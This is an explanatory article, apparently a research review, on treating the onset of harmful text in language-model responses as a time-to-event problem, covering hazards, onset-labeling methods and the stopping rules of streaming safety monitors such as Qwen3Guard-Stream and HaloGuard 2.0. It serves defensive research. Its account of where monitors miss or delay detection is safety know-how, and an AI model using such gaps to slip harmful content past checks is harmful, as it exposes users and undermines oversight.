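# Survival analysis of when harmful content begins in a language model's response

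## What does it mean to treat harmful output as a time-to-event problem?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Biostatisticians use it for deaths and sociologists for marriages and divorces, and Panis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, recommend it to psychologists who measure how quickly people press a button. In 2025 and 2026, a few researchers began to apply it to harmful text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The event is the response turning harmful, for example when an answer that began with generalities gives the first usable step for making a weapon. Time is measured by how much text the model has written by then.

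A time-to-event analysis must define the event, the starting point and the unit of time. Here, time starts at the beginning of the response and is counted in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model produces one after another. The event is the first token at which the response becomes harmful under a stated policy, and the position of that token is called the onset.

### Text that arrives piece by piece

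A language model writes a response one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the user's request and the part of the response written so far (the prefix), then picks one and adds it to the prefix. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can lead to very different responses. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) shows three attempts by one model at the same number-theory problem. One gave a correct answer after 1,478 tokens, one gave a wrong answer after 3,032, and one was still calculating when it hit the limit of 4,096. Similarly, a model may refuse a dangerous request on one attempt and give instructions on the next, and when two responses both turn harmful, the harm may begin hundreds of tokens later in one than in the other.

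Many services show text to the user while the model is still writing it. OpenAI's interface sends the whole output at once by default, but its *streaming responses* guide explains how developers can display the beginning while the model generates the rest. The guide warns that partial text is harder to moderate, and that OpenAI's moderation scores, which rate text for categories such as violence and self-harm, come only after the full output is available. OpenAI's moderation guide advises developers to review those scores before they show the output to anyone. A developer who streams cannot follow that advice, because the user already has the text when the scores arrive.

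Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call the interval in which unsafe text is already on display an exposure window. A service can avoid this exposure by withholding the response until it has checked the finished text, but the user then has to wait. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, likewise write that a service that checks only complete outputs either shows harmful text before withdrawing it or slows down. Withdrawal also does little good when the information itself is harmful, since the reader may have memorized or copied a recipe before it is deleted from the screen.

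A response is usually labeled safe or harmful as a whole, and the label doesn't record where the harm begins. A 300-token response that turns harmful at token 20 gets the same label as one that turns harmful at token 280. The difference matters for a streaming monitor, a system that scores the response as it grows and can cut it off. Stopping at token 150 prevents all of the harm in the second response, but by then the first has been harmful for 130 tokens.

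### Onset, hazard and survival

Write T for the onset, counted in tokens from the start of the response. The central quantity of survival analysis is the hazard, the probability that the onset falls at token t, given that it has not occurred earlier:

h(t) = P(T = t given T ≥ t)

Panis and colleagues describe the hazard as the probability that an event "we are still waiting for" will occur now. The hazard at token 200 therefore concerns only responses that the model is still writing and that have not turned harmful before that token. These responses form the at-risk set. The set excludes a refusal that ended at token 60 and a response that turned harmful at token 90, even if the model is still adding to the harmful one. The hazard at token t is estimated from data by dividing the number of responses that first turn harmful at t by the size of the at-risk set at t.

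When time is measured in whole steps, such as tokens, the hazard is a probability between 0 and 1. Textbooks that treat time as continuous define the hazard as a rate, which can exceed 1. *Survival prediction models* draws the same distinction.

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the onset has not occurred by token t. To be harmless after three tokens, a response has to get past the first, then the second, then the third, so the chances of getting past each one multiply:

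S(t) = P(T > t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Small hazards add up quickly under this formula. If the hazard were a constant 0.1 percent per token and nothing else could end a response, about 26 percent of responses would turn harmful by token 300 and 63 percent by token 1,000.

### A life table for 1,000 responses

The standard way to lay out such data is a life table, which shows how many members leave a group in each successive interval and why. The hypothetical one below groups tokens into blocks of 100 and assumes that the service cuts responses off at 300 tokens.

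| Tokens | At risk at the start | Turn harmful | End safely | Still harmless and running | Hazard of onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1,000 | 40 | 360 | 600 | 4% |
| 101–200 | 600 | 30 | 270 | 300 | 5% |
| 201–300 | 300 | 30 | 120 | 150 | 10% |

The number of onsets is highest in the first block, at 40, and falls to 30 in each of the next two, while the hazard rises from 4 percent to 5 and then to 10. Dividing a block's count by all 1,000 responses gives the chance, before a response begins, that it will turn harmful in that block. A company can use this figure to plan how many incidents to expect and where in the text its reviewers will find them. The hazard is the chance that a response with no harm so far will turn harmful in the block it is now entering. Monitoring a live response requires the hazard, because only responses still in the at-risk set can be stopped before harm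 begins.

The number of onsets can fall while the hazard rises, if the at-risk set shrinks faster than the onsets do. This is common in real data. Panis and colleagues give a life table for one participant who had 600 milliseconds to respond to a target in each of 220 trials. Over three successive 40-millisecond intervals, the number of responses fell from 48 to 37 to 32. The number of trials still waiting for a response fell faster, from 134 to 86 to 49, so the hazard rose from 0.36 to 0.43 to 0.65.

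The later hazards are also less certain because fewer responses remain at risk. Panis and colleagues give each hazard the usual standard error of a proportion, the square root of h(1 − h)/n, where n is the number at risk. For the 1,000 responses, the standard errors are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points. The rise from 4 to 5 percent could therefore easily be due to chance, but the rise from 5 to 10 percent probably is not. With 100 responses instead of 1,000, the last block would have only three onsets, and we could learn almost nothing about the end of the response, where the hazard in this table is highest.

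The percentages are hazards for blocks of 100 tokens, and the hazard at a single token is far smaller. If responses leave the risk set at an even rate within each block, about 800 are at risk at a typical token of the first block, 450 in the second and 225 in the third. The hazard per token is then roughly 1 in 2,000, 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 750. Anyone building a monitor on token hazards has to add up these small numbers over a stretch of text before they seem large enough to justify acting.

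Of the 1,000 responses, 100 turned harmful by the cap, but multiplying the three harmless shares, 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.90, gives 0.82, which implies that 18 percent did. The product matches the observed share only if responses leave the at-risk set only through onset, and here most leave by ending safely. Statisticians call such endings competing events. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) explains that the survival term then has to come from the hazards of all the endings together.

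### What a rising hazard does not mean

The hazard in the last column can rise even if no individual response becomes more dangerous as the model writes, because responses that carry no risk may end sooner and leave the risky ones behind. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 responses carry no risk, such as polite refusals, and 400 carry a 10 percent hazard in every block. The first block then has 40 onsets among 1,000 responses, or 4 percent. If 300 of the riskless responses and 60 of the risky ones end safely in that block, the second block opens with 300 of each and has 30 onsets among 600, or 5 percent. If the 270 safe endings in the second block are all riskless responses, the third opens with 270 risky responses and 30 riskless ones, and the expected number of onsets is 27 among 300, or 9 percent.

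The hazard rises from 4 to 5 to 9 percent even though no individual response becomes riskier. It rises only because harmless responses finish and drop out, which leaves a larger share of risky ones. A hazard curve averaged over all responses therefore describes the group that remains at each point. Determining whether the risk within a response is growing requires further information about that response (the request, the wording so far, the model's internal state).

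The hazard for a block also doesn't measure the eventual risk, which is the chance that a response still harmless at the start of the block turns harmful at any point before the cap. That risk is 100 in 1,000 at the start of the first block, 60 in 600 at the start of the second, and 30 in 300 at the start of the third, or 10 percent each time. The hazard more than doubles across the table while the eventual risk stays the same, because the same total risk is spread over less remaining text. Whether a response will turn harmful and how soon are separate forecasts, and a monitor can be built on either. Kavumba and colleagues chose something close to the eventual risk. Their system estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a prefix would be, judged as complete responses. Averaged over the harmless responses in the table, such a score would stay flat while a hazard score would rise.

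### What the framing offers

The most immediate benefit is seeing where in a response the risk is concentrated. If the hazard is highest in the first few dozen tokens, a service can check a short opening passage before releasing it, then stream the rest with less concern. If the hazard rises later, as in the table, checking only the opening gives false reassurance. Response-level labels can't distinguish these two patterns, and onset counts can suggest the wrong one.

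Survival methods also use responses that were not observed to the end. In the table, 150 responses reach the cap while still harmless. They can't be called safe, since some might have become harmful at token 320. Excluding them would discard 300 tokens of harmless text from each response and distort the estimates. The at-risk set in the last block would shrink to 150, and its hazard would double to 20 percent. Survival analysis instead treats these responses as censored, meaning that only a bound on the onset is known, and keeps them in the at-risk set for as long as they were observed.

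A hazard is also, by definition, a forecast of harm that has not yet begun. Many streaming monitors are instead trained to detect whether the prefix is already harmful, so their alarm depends on text that exists and that the user may have read. Kavumba and colleagues give the example "To build a bomb, first you must", which such a monitor may well pass because it contains no instruction yet. Two systems apply forecasting at the token level. *AERIC* (2026) trains one of its scores to predict whether the onset lies within a short horizon, and *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a hazard at every token and accumulates it into a running risk.

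### Tokens, turns, attempts and samples

Most published survival studies of language models measure time in different units. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, use the same hazard and survival formulas but measure time in conversation turns. After nine models had answered a question correctly, they faced up to eight follow-ups designed to talk them out of it, and the event was the first answer that departed from the correct one. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) counts the steps an AI agent takes before it first makes a claim when it could have deferred. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts the attack strategies a tester tries before one gets illicit help from a model. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many responses to one prompt a model must generate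 before an unsafe one appears.

The information a hazard gives depends on whether the clock counts responses or tokens. Davidov and colleagues point out that if repeated responses are independent, the number of responses until the first harmful one follows a geometric distribution, which has a constant hazard. If the 1,000 responses in the life table all came from one prompt, each new sample would have a 10 percent chance of turning harmful before the cap, and it would take ten samples on average to get a harmful one. That figure is useful for setting a limit on retries, but it doesn't show whether the harm starts at token 20 or token 280. Tokens are not independent draws, because the model conditions each one on the whole prefix, so there is no reason to expect a constant hazard along a response.

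Some studies measure time in tokens but are not about harm. Jiang and colleagues define the events as correct and incorrect completion of a mathematics problem. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, look for positions where swapping one token for a likely alternative would change the final answer. These studies show that survival methods can handle token-by-token data, but they are weak evidence about how harm is distributed within a response. Results measured in turns or attack attempts are even weaker evidence, because a model that first produces harmful content on the fifth turn may begin it in the first sentence of that turn or the last.

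### Two questions to test

How useful the time-to-event framing is depends first on how accurately a hazard model describes where harm begins. If the model assigns a set of prefixes a 5 percent chance of onset within the next 100 tokens, harm should begin within those tokens for about 5 percent of the prefixes. This should hold in responses the model was not fitted to, and late in a response as well as early.

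The other question is whether a monitor built on hazards times its interventions better than a per-token classifier, which scores whether the prefix is already harmful. Better timing means stopping a response closer to the onset of harm, or before it, without cutting off more harmless responses.

The life table describes its 1,000 responses perfectly but is close to useless as a rule for when to stop a response. If a service acted on the 10 percent hazard by ending every response at token 200, it would prevent 30 onsets but cut short 270 responses that would have stayed harmless up to the cap. Suppose instead that a monitor could use the text or the model's internal state to split the 300 responses at risk into 60 with a hazard of 40 percent and 240 with a hazard of 2.5 percent. The average hazard would still be 10 percent, but stopping only the 60 would prevent 24 of the 30 onsets and cut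 short 36 harmless responses. A hazard monitor's value lies almost entirely in this ability to distinguish between responses at the same token, and measuring it requires knowing the token at which the harm began in each harmful response.

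## How is the first harmful token located, and where does it fall?

A life table needs an onset for every harmful response, but most safety datasets only label responses as a whole. Researchers have located the onset by labeling sentences, sampling continuations, asking a person or a judge model (a language model that grades text) to mark it, or writing responses in which harm begins at a chosen point. These methods can place the onset of the same response at quite different tokens. Published figures for how often harm begins at the very start of a response range from about 1 to about 98 percent.

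### What counts as the first harmful token

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) give the most exact definition in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report on an open streaming monitor. They place the onset at the character where the first policy-breaking passage begins. If a response restates the question and adds a caveat, or opens with a refusal, but then gives a dangerous procedure, the onset is where the procedure starts. To convert the character position to a token, they take the first token that ends after it, so a token that straddles the boundary counts as harmful. Storing the character position is sensible because models split text into tokens differently, so a token number from one model is of little use with another.

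This definition relies on hindsight. Li and colleagues quote a response that calls poaching illegal and damaging to local communities, then continues with "However", mentions people determined to do it anyway, and announces a step-by-step guide. The onset could be at "However", at the announcement or at the first step. Someone who stops reading at "However" has read nothing harmful, and only the rest of the response shows that the harmful passage starts about there. A label for the start of a harmful passage will therefore tend to come earlier than a label for the first prefix that is harmful on its own. The difference may be only part of a sentence, which hardly matters for hazards over blocks of 100 tokens but matters a great deal for hazards at single tokens.

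### Sentence labels and parts of speech

Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 request-response pairs with a label on every word. They took responses from the safety dataset WildGuard and generated more with an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B, modified so that it rarely refuses. A language model then split each response into sentences and marked each as harmful or benign. Li and colleagues kept a harmful response only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a benign response only if it had none. Within the harmful sentences, they labeled content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, and function words such as "of" and "and" as benign.

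Li and colleagues chose this part-of-speech rule after rejecting two other methods. One compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its uncensored version gave to each token, and marked the tokens where the two differed widely. The other asked GPT-4o-mini to delete words until the response was harmless, and marked the deleted words. Li and colleagues read the resulting labels and found neither set reasonable. A monitor trained on the part-of-speech labels also scored 97.9 out of 100, against 89.9 and 92.8 for monitors trained on the other two sets. However, these scores measure how well the monitors judge whole responses, so they don't show that the rule finds the right word.

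The rule can't identify where in a sentence the harm begins, because every content word in a harmful sentence gets the same label. In a hacking guide whose first harmful sentence is "Find the victim's email address", the rule places the onset at "Find". The sentence labels probably also place the onset too early. The labeling instructions covered "harmful or sensitive" sentences, and a sensitive sentence, such as one that names a crime to condemn it, can come well before any harm.

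The size of the final dataset also supports this. Li and colleagues collected 29,564 benign responses and kept 16,245. If the consistency check accounts for the whole loss, the language model found a harmful sentence in 45 percent of the responses that were benign overall. The check also removed 1,227 of 14,064 harmful responses. These presumably had no sentence that looked harmful by itself, perhaps because the harm lay in the combination, and this method can't give them an onset.

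### Continuations sampled from every prefix

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, search for the onset one prefix at a time. Qwen3Guard is a family of safety classifiers, and its streaming version needs token labels for training. For each response labeled unsafe, Zhao and colleagues take the first token, then the first two tokens, and so on to the end. Several language models write continuations of each prefix, known as rollouts, and a classifier judges every completed response. A prefix passes this test if

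(rollouts judged unsafe or controversial) / (all rollouts from the prefix) ≥ 0.85

The 85 percent threshold agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments.

The share of harmful rollouts estimates a prefix's eventual risk rather than its hazard, so it can be high before the response contains any harm. For example, a model that readily complies may write something dangerous after almost any opening. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second test, in which Qwen3-235B, a large model, judges whether each prefix that passed the first test is unsafe as it stands. The onset is the first token at which the prefix passes both tests. That token and all later ones get the response's label, and all earlier ones count as safe.

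The result depends on which models write the rollouts. Kavumba and colleagues trained their forecasting monitor on similar rollouts and compared the models that generated them. With rollouts from Llama 3 8B, the monitor stopped 93.8 percent of harmful responses by the end of the first harmful sentence, compared with 85.9 percent with rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B. They warn that generators that refuse too often lower the measured risk, while overly compliant ones lead to high risk scores for generic openings.

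Chance also makes the rollout test select earlier tokens, because the method takes the earliest prefix that passes and a long response has hundreds of prefixes that could pass by luck. Suppose the true share of harmful continuations is 70 percent throughout a stretch of 20 tokens, and each prefix gets ten rollouts. Each prefix then has about a 15 percent chance of passing with at least nine harmful rollouts. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 96 percent, although none of them should. The second test can catch these errors, but the location then depends entirely on the judge.

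Rollouts also take a lot of compute. At ten per prefix, a 300-token response needs 3,000 continuations. Kavumba and colleagues reduce the compute by scoring prefixes densely at the start of long responses and sparsely afterward, which is enough for a forecast but would locate an onset less precisely. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a monitor that needs no token-level labels.

### Marks from people and from judge models

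People tend to disagree about which token is the first harmful one. For their test set, QwenGuardTest, Zhao and colleagues therefore asked annotators only for the first sentence where the response becomes unsafe or controversial. In one reply to a question about self-harm, the first sentence gives general background and the annotators chose the second. After removing responses with inconsistent annotations, Zhao and colleagues had 813 ordinary responses and 569 that also include the model's reasoning.

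A sentence label shows only that the onset falls somewhere within the sentence, which statisticians call interval censoring. Kavumba and colleagues note that the marked sentence typically begins with neutral words, so its first token is a poor estimate of the onset. They therefore measure a monitor's timing against the end of the sentence. This is a fairer test of the monitor, but the end of the sentence usually comes after the true onset. Annotators are likely to pick different sentences when a response moves gradually from general facts into instructions, so removing disputed responses probably makes the test set easier.

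Judge models are cheaper and can be prompted to name a single word. In *Kelp*, which describes another streaming monitor, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the language model Kimi-K2 to find the first harmful word in each response and recorded its position in words. In a separate check on whole responses, Kimi-K2 agreed with human labels 97 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the classifier published with the human-labeled dataset. This is good evidence that Kimi-K2 can recognize harmful responses, but weak evidence that it locates the first harmful word correctly, since a judge could easily pick the most alarming word rather than the first usable instruction.

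For their first training corpus, Lenin and colleagues asked a judge to quote the first unsafe span word for word, then searched for the quotation in the response. Requiring a match guards against invented passages, but the judge can still begin quoting too early. When two judges disagreed about a response, Lenin and colleagues gave it no onset and left it out of training.

### Onsets built in at generation

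For their second corpus of 106,043 responses, Lenin and colleagues instead generated the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful part began. Each unsafe response is also paired with a safe one that answers the same request in similar words and at similar length.

The same model has to write both twins. In an early version, different models wrote them, and a monitor trained on these twins could tell 88 percent of pairs apart, up from 13.9 percent, but its average score on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of the gap between these gains to the monitor having learned each generator's writing style.

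Even a known join only approximates the onset, because the harmful piece may open with a few neutral words. A larger limitation is that the researchers chose where the harm would fall. By design, 51.2 percent of the unsafe responses in this corpus start with harmless text. The corpus can therefore be used to test whether a monitor finds an onset, but not to estimate where onsets fall in responses a model writes on its own.

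When the data doesn't mark where harmful content begins, the simplest option is to treat a harmful response as harmful from its first token. Lenin and colleagues do this for the 251,791 unsafe responses in their multilingual training data, which has only response-level labels. A hazard model fitted to such data would place all the risk at the first token, purely because of the labeling rule.

### Where onsets fall

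The figures for the start of the response look irreconcilable.

| Source | What marks the onset | Share of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Lenin and colleagues, first corpus | Start of the unsafe span a judge quotes | 97.8% at the first token |
| Kavumba and colleagues, on QwenGuardTest | Earliest unsafe sentence, chosen by people | 91% in the first sentence |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | First harmful word, named by a judge | 1.25% in the first ten words |

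In the first HaloGuard corpus, only 3,122 of 144,721 unsafe responses have any safe text before the harm. Li, Wu and colleagues sorted their onsets into words 0–9, 10–49, 50–99, 100–999, and 1,000 onward, counting from zero. They conclude that harm usually follows harmless text, and train their monitor to treat the first few tokens of every response as safe.

Li and colleagues found a fourth pattern in FineHarm, where harmful words are spread roughly evenly across responses. A response may have a hundred harmful words but only one onset, so this even spread is compatible with early onsets. The average harmful response to a harmful request in FineHarm has about 21 sentences, of which 46 percent, or about ten, are harmful. If those ten were scattered at random, the first would fall on average at sentence (21 + 1) / (10 + 1) = 2. Sentences average about 20 words, so the typical onset would be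 somewhere around words 21 to 40. This is only a rough guide, because harmful sentences probably cluster, which would push the first one later. Still, it shows that harm could begin early in most responses but almost never in the first ten words.

### Why the figures disagree

Part of the gap comes from the definition of harm. For example, a response might open with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" and reach its first dangerous instruction at the twentieth word. A judge that quotes the harmful passage may start at "Sure", which puts the onset at the first token. An annotator who has to choose a sentence may well choose the first. A judge asked for the first harmful word can skip the announcement and name a word in the instruction. The same response would then be consistent with all three rows of the table. FineHarm's labeling instructions include a similar example, where a sentence counts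 as harmful even though it only announces steps for hurting a public figure.

Where harm begins also depends on the policy. A rude response that gives no dangerous help is safe under the policy that Lenin and colleagues use, but it becomes harmful at the first insult under a policy against abuse.

The generating model probably matters just as much, because safety training that fails to prevent a harmful answer may still delay it by a paragraph. Lenin and colleagues got their harmful answers from models with reduced safety training, and they note that such models tend to start answering immediately. Li, Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from ten widely used models with ordinary safety training. One response they print, from Qwen3-8B, opens with a disclaimer that the exercise is hypothetical and meant for defense, continues with a story about cyber threats, and only then gives concrete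 technical steps.

When the harm begins also depends on the request. One FineHarm prompt asks the model to sort some numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to hack into an email account and suggest a breakfast recipe, so a model that answers in order reaches the harmful part only after the poem. Most prompts behind harmful responses are more direct, and only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses in FineHarm came from harmless requests. Lenin and colleagues worry about cases like a benign question on pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. FineHarm has too few responses of this kind to show much about when such drift begins.

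Harmful content can begin late only in a long response. Li, Wu and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens, for example, which allows onsets beyond token 1,000. Comparing onset positions across datasets therefore confounds the timing of harm with the length of the responses.

A hazard handles length better, because it counts only responses that are still running. None of the figures in the table is a hazard, since they all leave out the responses that stayed harmless. The two HaloGuard corpora contain both kinds, which allows a rough calculation:

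| Corpus | Responses | Harmful at the first token | Of the rest, harmful later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 478,532 | 141,599 (29.6%) | 3,122 of 336,933 (0.9%) |
| Second | 106,043 | 26,002 (24.5%) | 27,280 of 80,041 (34.1%) |

The hazards at the first token are similar, but after a harmless first token, a response in the second corpus is about 37 times as likely to turn harmful. The same team built both corpora under the same policy, so the difference comes from how they produced the responses and marked the onsets. A hazard model fitted to one corpus would predict the other badly, and there is no reason to expect either corpus to match a real service's traffic. The first corpus has another drawback. Lenin and colleagues found that a monitor trained on it can do well by classifying the request alone.

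### How mixing prompts makes the hazard fall

A hazard that is high at the start and low afterward can mean that responses become safer as they go on, but it can also appear when none of them do, because the data mix dangerous prompts with mild ones.

Suppose a service produces 10,000 responses. Of these, 2,000 answer high-risk prompts and have a hazard of 50 percent in every block of 100 tokens. The other 8,000 answer low-risk prompts and have a hazard of 2.5 percent per block. For simplicity, no response ends before the cap.

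| Tokens | High-risk, still harmless | Low-risk, still harmless | Expected onsets | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 + 200 | 12.0% |
| 101–200 | 1,000 | 7,800 | 500 + 195 | 7.9% |
| 201–300 | 500 | 7,605 | 250 + 190 | 5.4% |

The pooled hazard falls by more than half even though both groups keep exactly the same hazard throughout. High-risk responses turn harmful quickly and leave the at-risk set, so their share of it drops from 20 percent to 11 and then to 6. The pooled hazard is an average of the two hazards, weighted by these shares:

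h(t) = w(t) × 0.5 + (1 − w(t)) × 0.025

Here w(t) is the high-risk share of the at-risk set at the start of block t. As high-risk responses leave the set, the pooled hazard falls toward 2.5 percent.

A service that relied only on the pooled column might check the first 100 tokens carefully and the rest less carefully. It would then miss 1,135 of the 2,335 onsets in the table, almost half. If a response to a high-risk prompt is still harmless at token 200, the chance that harm begins in the next block is 50 percent, the same as at the start.

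Mixing can also make a pooled hazard rise, as in the earlier example where refusals, which carried no risk, ended first. Real data contain both effects, so we can infer little from the shape of a pooled curve about what happens within a response. The drop from 29.6 percent to under 1 percent in the first HaloGuard corpus could result largely from mixing, since its generators range from models that refuse to models that comply at once.

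Statisticians call such unmeasured differences frailty, a term from medical studies in which the frailest patients die first and the survivors look increasingly robust. A simple frailty model gives each prompt its own multiplier on a shared hazard and estimates how widely the multipliers vary. Estimating that spread reliably requires several responses to the same prompt. Li, Wu and colleagues' benchmark can't provide these because they turned off random sampling, so each model gave one fixed response per prompt. Grouping responses by type of request and by model would account for some of the differences, but prompts within a group would still vary.

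### Where the clock starts when a model reasons first

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The clock can start at the first token of either the reasoning or the answer, and the better choice depends on the harm being studied. If a service hides the reasoning, the user can be exposed only to the answer, so the clock should start there. If the service displays the reasoning, the clock has to start with the reasoning, because harmful text can reach the user at that point.

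Harm is harder to define in a model's reasoning. A model may discuss a dangerous request for several hundred tokens before declining it, and a judge has to decide whether that discussion is itself harmful. Lenin and colleagues trained their monitor only on final responses and left reasoning for later work. Zhao and colleagues included reasoning and found unsafe content significantly harder to detect there because the writing is informal and loosely structured.

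The point from which tokens are counted can completely change the shape of the hazard. Suppose that every harmful answer turns harmful at its twentieth token, and that the reasoning before it is anywhere from 200 to 2,000 tokens long. The hazard has a sharp peak at token 20 when tokens are counted from the start of the answer, but counting from the start of the reasoning scatters the onsets between tokens 220 and 2,020 and removes the peak. An analyst who counts from the start of the reasoning could miss that checking the first 20 tokens of the answer would catch every case.

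The later clock also has a drawback, because much of the risk may be settled before it starts. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They identified directions in the models' internal states associated with refusal, then measured how strongly each token's state pointed along them. This refusal signal was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they processed a harmful request. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models.

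Yang and colleagues then forced the reasoning to begin with one safety-related token, such as "Safety". On a benchmark of harmful requests, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that the first token affects what follows, but it doesn't show where harmful text begins. The vast majority of responses the team sampled opened with words like "Okay" or "Alright", including some that ended in a refusal.

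When the reasoning is hidden, a reasonable compromise is to start the clock at the answer and treat the reasoning as information known at time zero. A hazard model could then use the length of the reasoning, or the refusal signal at its first token, to separate risky answers from safe ones before the first visible word. If harm in the reasoning also counts, the reasoning needs its own clock, and only responses whose reasoning contains no harm should enter the at-risk set for the answer.

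## How do per-token classifiers decide when to stop a response?

Most streaming monitors are per-token classifiers. At every token they estimate the probability that the response has already turned harmful, and a stopping rule determines from these scores when to cut the response off. In the usual training data, the label is 0 for every token before the onset and 1 from the onset onward.

A score trained on these labels is not a hazard. If harmful content begins at token 50 of a 200-token response, a per-token classifier is trained on 49 negative examples and 151 positive ones. A hazard model is trained on the same 49 negatives but only one positive, because the response leaves the at-risk set after onset. Some monitors are trained without onset labels, and every token is given the label of the whole response, which makes all 200 tokens positive.

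| Label on each token | Negatives | Positives | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from the onset on | 49 | 151 | Chance that harm has already begun |
| 1 at the onset, later tokens left out | 49 | 1 | Chance that harm begins at this token (the hazard) |
| Label of the whole response | 0 | 200 | Chance that the finished response is harmful |

The per-token classifier estimates P(T ≤ t) from the text up to and including token t, while a hazard model forecasts the hazard at token t from only the text before it. In the earlier example with a constant hazard of 0.1 percent per token, a classifier given only the token's position would output 0.26 at token 300, while a hazard model would output 0.001.

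A classifier that reads the text can do far better than that, because the prefix usually shows whether harm has begun. An ideal classifier would score the example close to 0 through token 49 and close to 1 from token 50. It would give no warning at token 49, even if nearly every likely continuation were harmful.

Most of the 151 positives also give the classifier little information about timing. If it reacts ten tokens late, it still labels 190 of the 200 tokens correctly, but the user has received ten tokens of harmful text. Lenin and colleagues counter this in HaloGuard 2.0 by weighting tokens within 16 positions of the onset five times as much as other tokens in the first phase of training and three times as much in the second. In the example, these 33 tokens would make up 17 percent of the training signal without weighting, 50 percent with the fivefold weight and 37 percent with the threefold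 weight.

### Rules for stopping

A monitor scores a response hundreds of times, and one false alarm can end the response. If each safe token had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false flag, a monitor that stopped at the first flag would cut off 39 percent of safe 500-token responses. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete responses and then ran it on growing prefixes. The model wrongly flagged 7 percent of benign responses when it scored complete responses and 37 percent when it scored them token by token.

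The Streaming Content Monitor stops a response once it has flagged k tokens as harmful. When its developers raised k from 1 to 10, precision (the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful) rose from about 84 to 98 percent, while recall (the share of harmful responses that the monitor caught) fell from about 99 to 91 percent. They suggest a small k for children's services and a larger one for customer support, where false alarms are more annoying than dangerous.

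The k tokens don't have to be adjacent, although Li, Wu and colleagues describe the rule as requiring consecutive ones. The count never resets, so long responses are more likely to trigger the rule by accident. If k is 4 and each safe token has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being falsely flagged, the monitor would stop about 2 percent of safe 200-token responses and 99 percent of safe 2,000-token responses.

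Qwen3Guard-Stream, by Zhao and colleagues, limits the build-up of false alarms over a long response by flagging the response only when the current token and the one before it both count as unsafe or controversial. This delays detection by one token. If each token independently had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the rule would cut the false-alarm rate on 500-token responses from 39 percent to about 0.05 percent. The benefit is probably much smaller because the classifier scores neighboring tokens from almost the same text, so their errors are not independent.

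The two-token rule can't catch a harmful answer that consists of a single token. HaloGuard 2.0 therefore stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two in a row score at least 0.70. The high threshold is meant for short, blatant answers and the lower one for gradual drift. An unsafe verdict is latched, meaning it stays unsafe even if later scores fall. This matches the labels, in which a response that has turned harmful stays harmful.

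Lenin and colleagues rejected any rule that could not fire within the first three tokens. They point out that rules based on long runs or averages do well on benchmarks because very short harmful answers are rare there. Even their own rule lets through the text between the onset of harmful content and the alarm, so for the most severe harms they advise services to hold back a short buffer of text.

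### Monitors trained on token labels

The Streaming Content Monitor is trained on the part-of-speech labels that Li and colleagues gave FineHarm. These labels mark only about a third of the words in harmful responses, so many tokens after the onset are labeled 0. The monitor's score is therefore closer to the chance that the current word adds to the harm, and the running count tracks what came before.

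The monitor trains on three losses at once. One compares each token's score with its label, and another trains a separate scorer that judges the complete response from its last token. A third, the logic loss, enforces consistency between them: if the complete response is harmful, at least one token should have a high score. Write c for the score of the complete response and m for the highest token score. The logic loss is then

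−log(1 − c + c × m)

If c is 0.9, the loss is 1.27 when m is 0.2 and 0.09 when m is 0.9. After training, the monitor drops the response scorer and keeps only the token scorer. Leaving out the logic loss lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 97.9 to 92.5 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version but only from 97.5 to 96.1 in the largest.

On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18 percent of their tokens. This is measured from the start of the response, so it includes any text before the harm began. The average harmful response in FineHarm has about 416 words, so 18 percent is roughly 75 words. If harm typically begins around words 21 to 40, as the sentence counts suggested, the user would have read a few dozen words of harmful text before the monitor stopped the response.

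Qwen3Guard-Stream adds a "controversial" class to the standard labels for content that some policies allow and others forbid. Its training loss weights all tokens equally, including those near the onset of harm. Zhao and colleagues report that it scores only about two points below the version that classifies complete responses. In 86 percent of the ordinary test responses, its first flag fell in the sentence where annotators had marked the start of the harm.

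That 86 percent is weaker evidence of good timing than it seems. Kavumba and colleagues report that harm begins in the first sentence of 91 percent of the harmful responses in this test set, so a monitor that flagged every response in its first sentence would do about as well.

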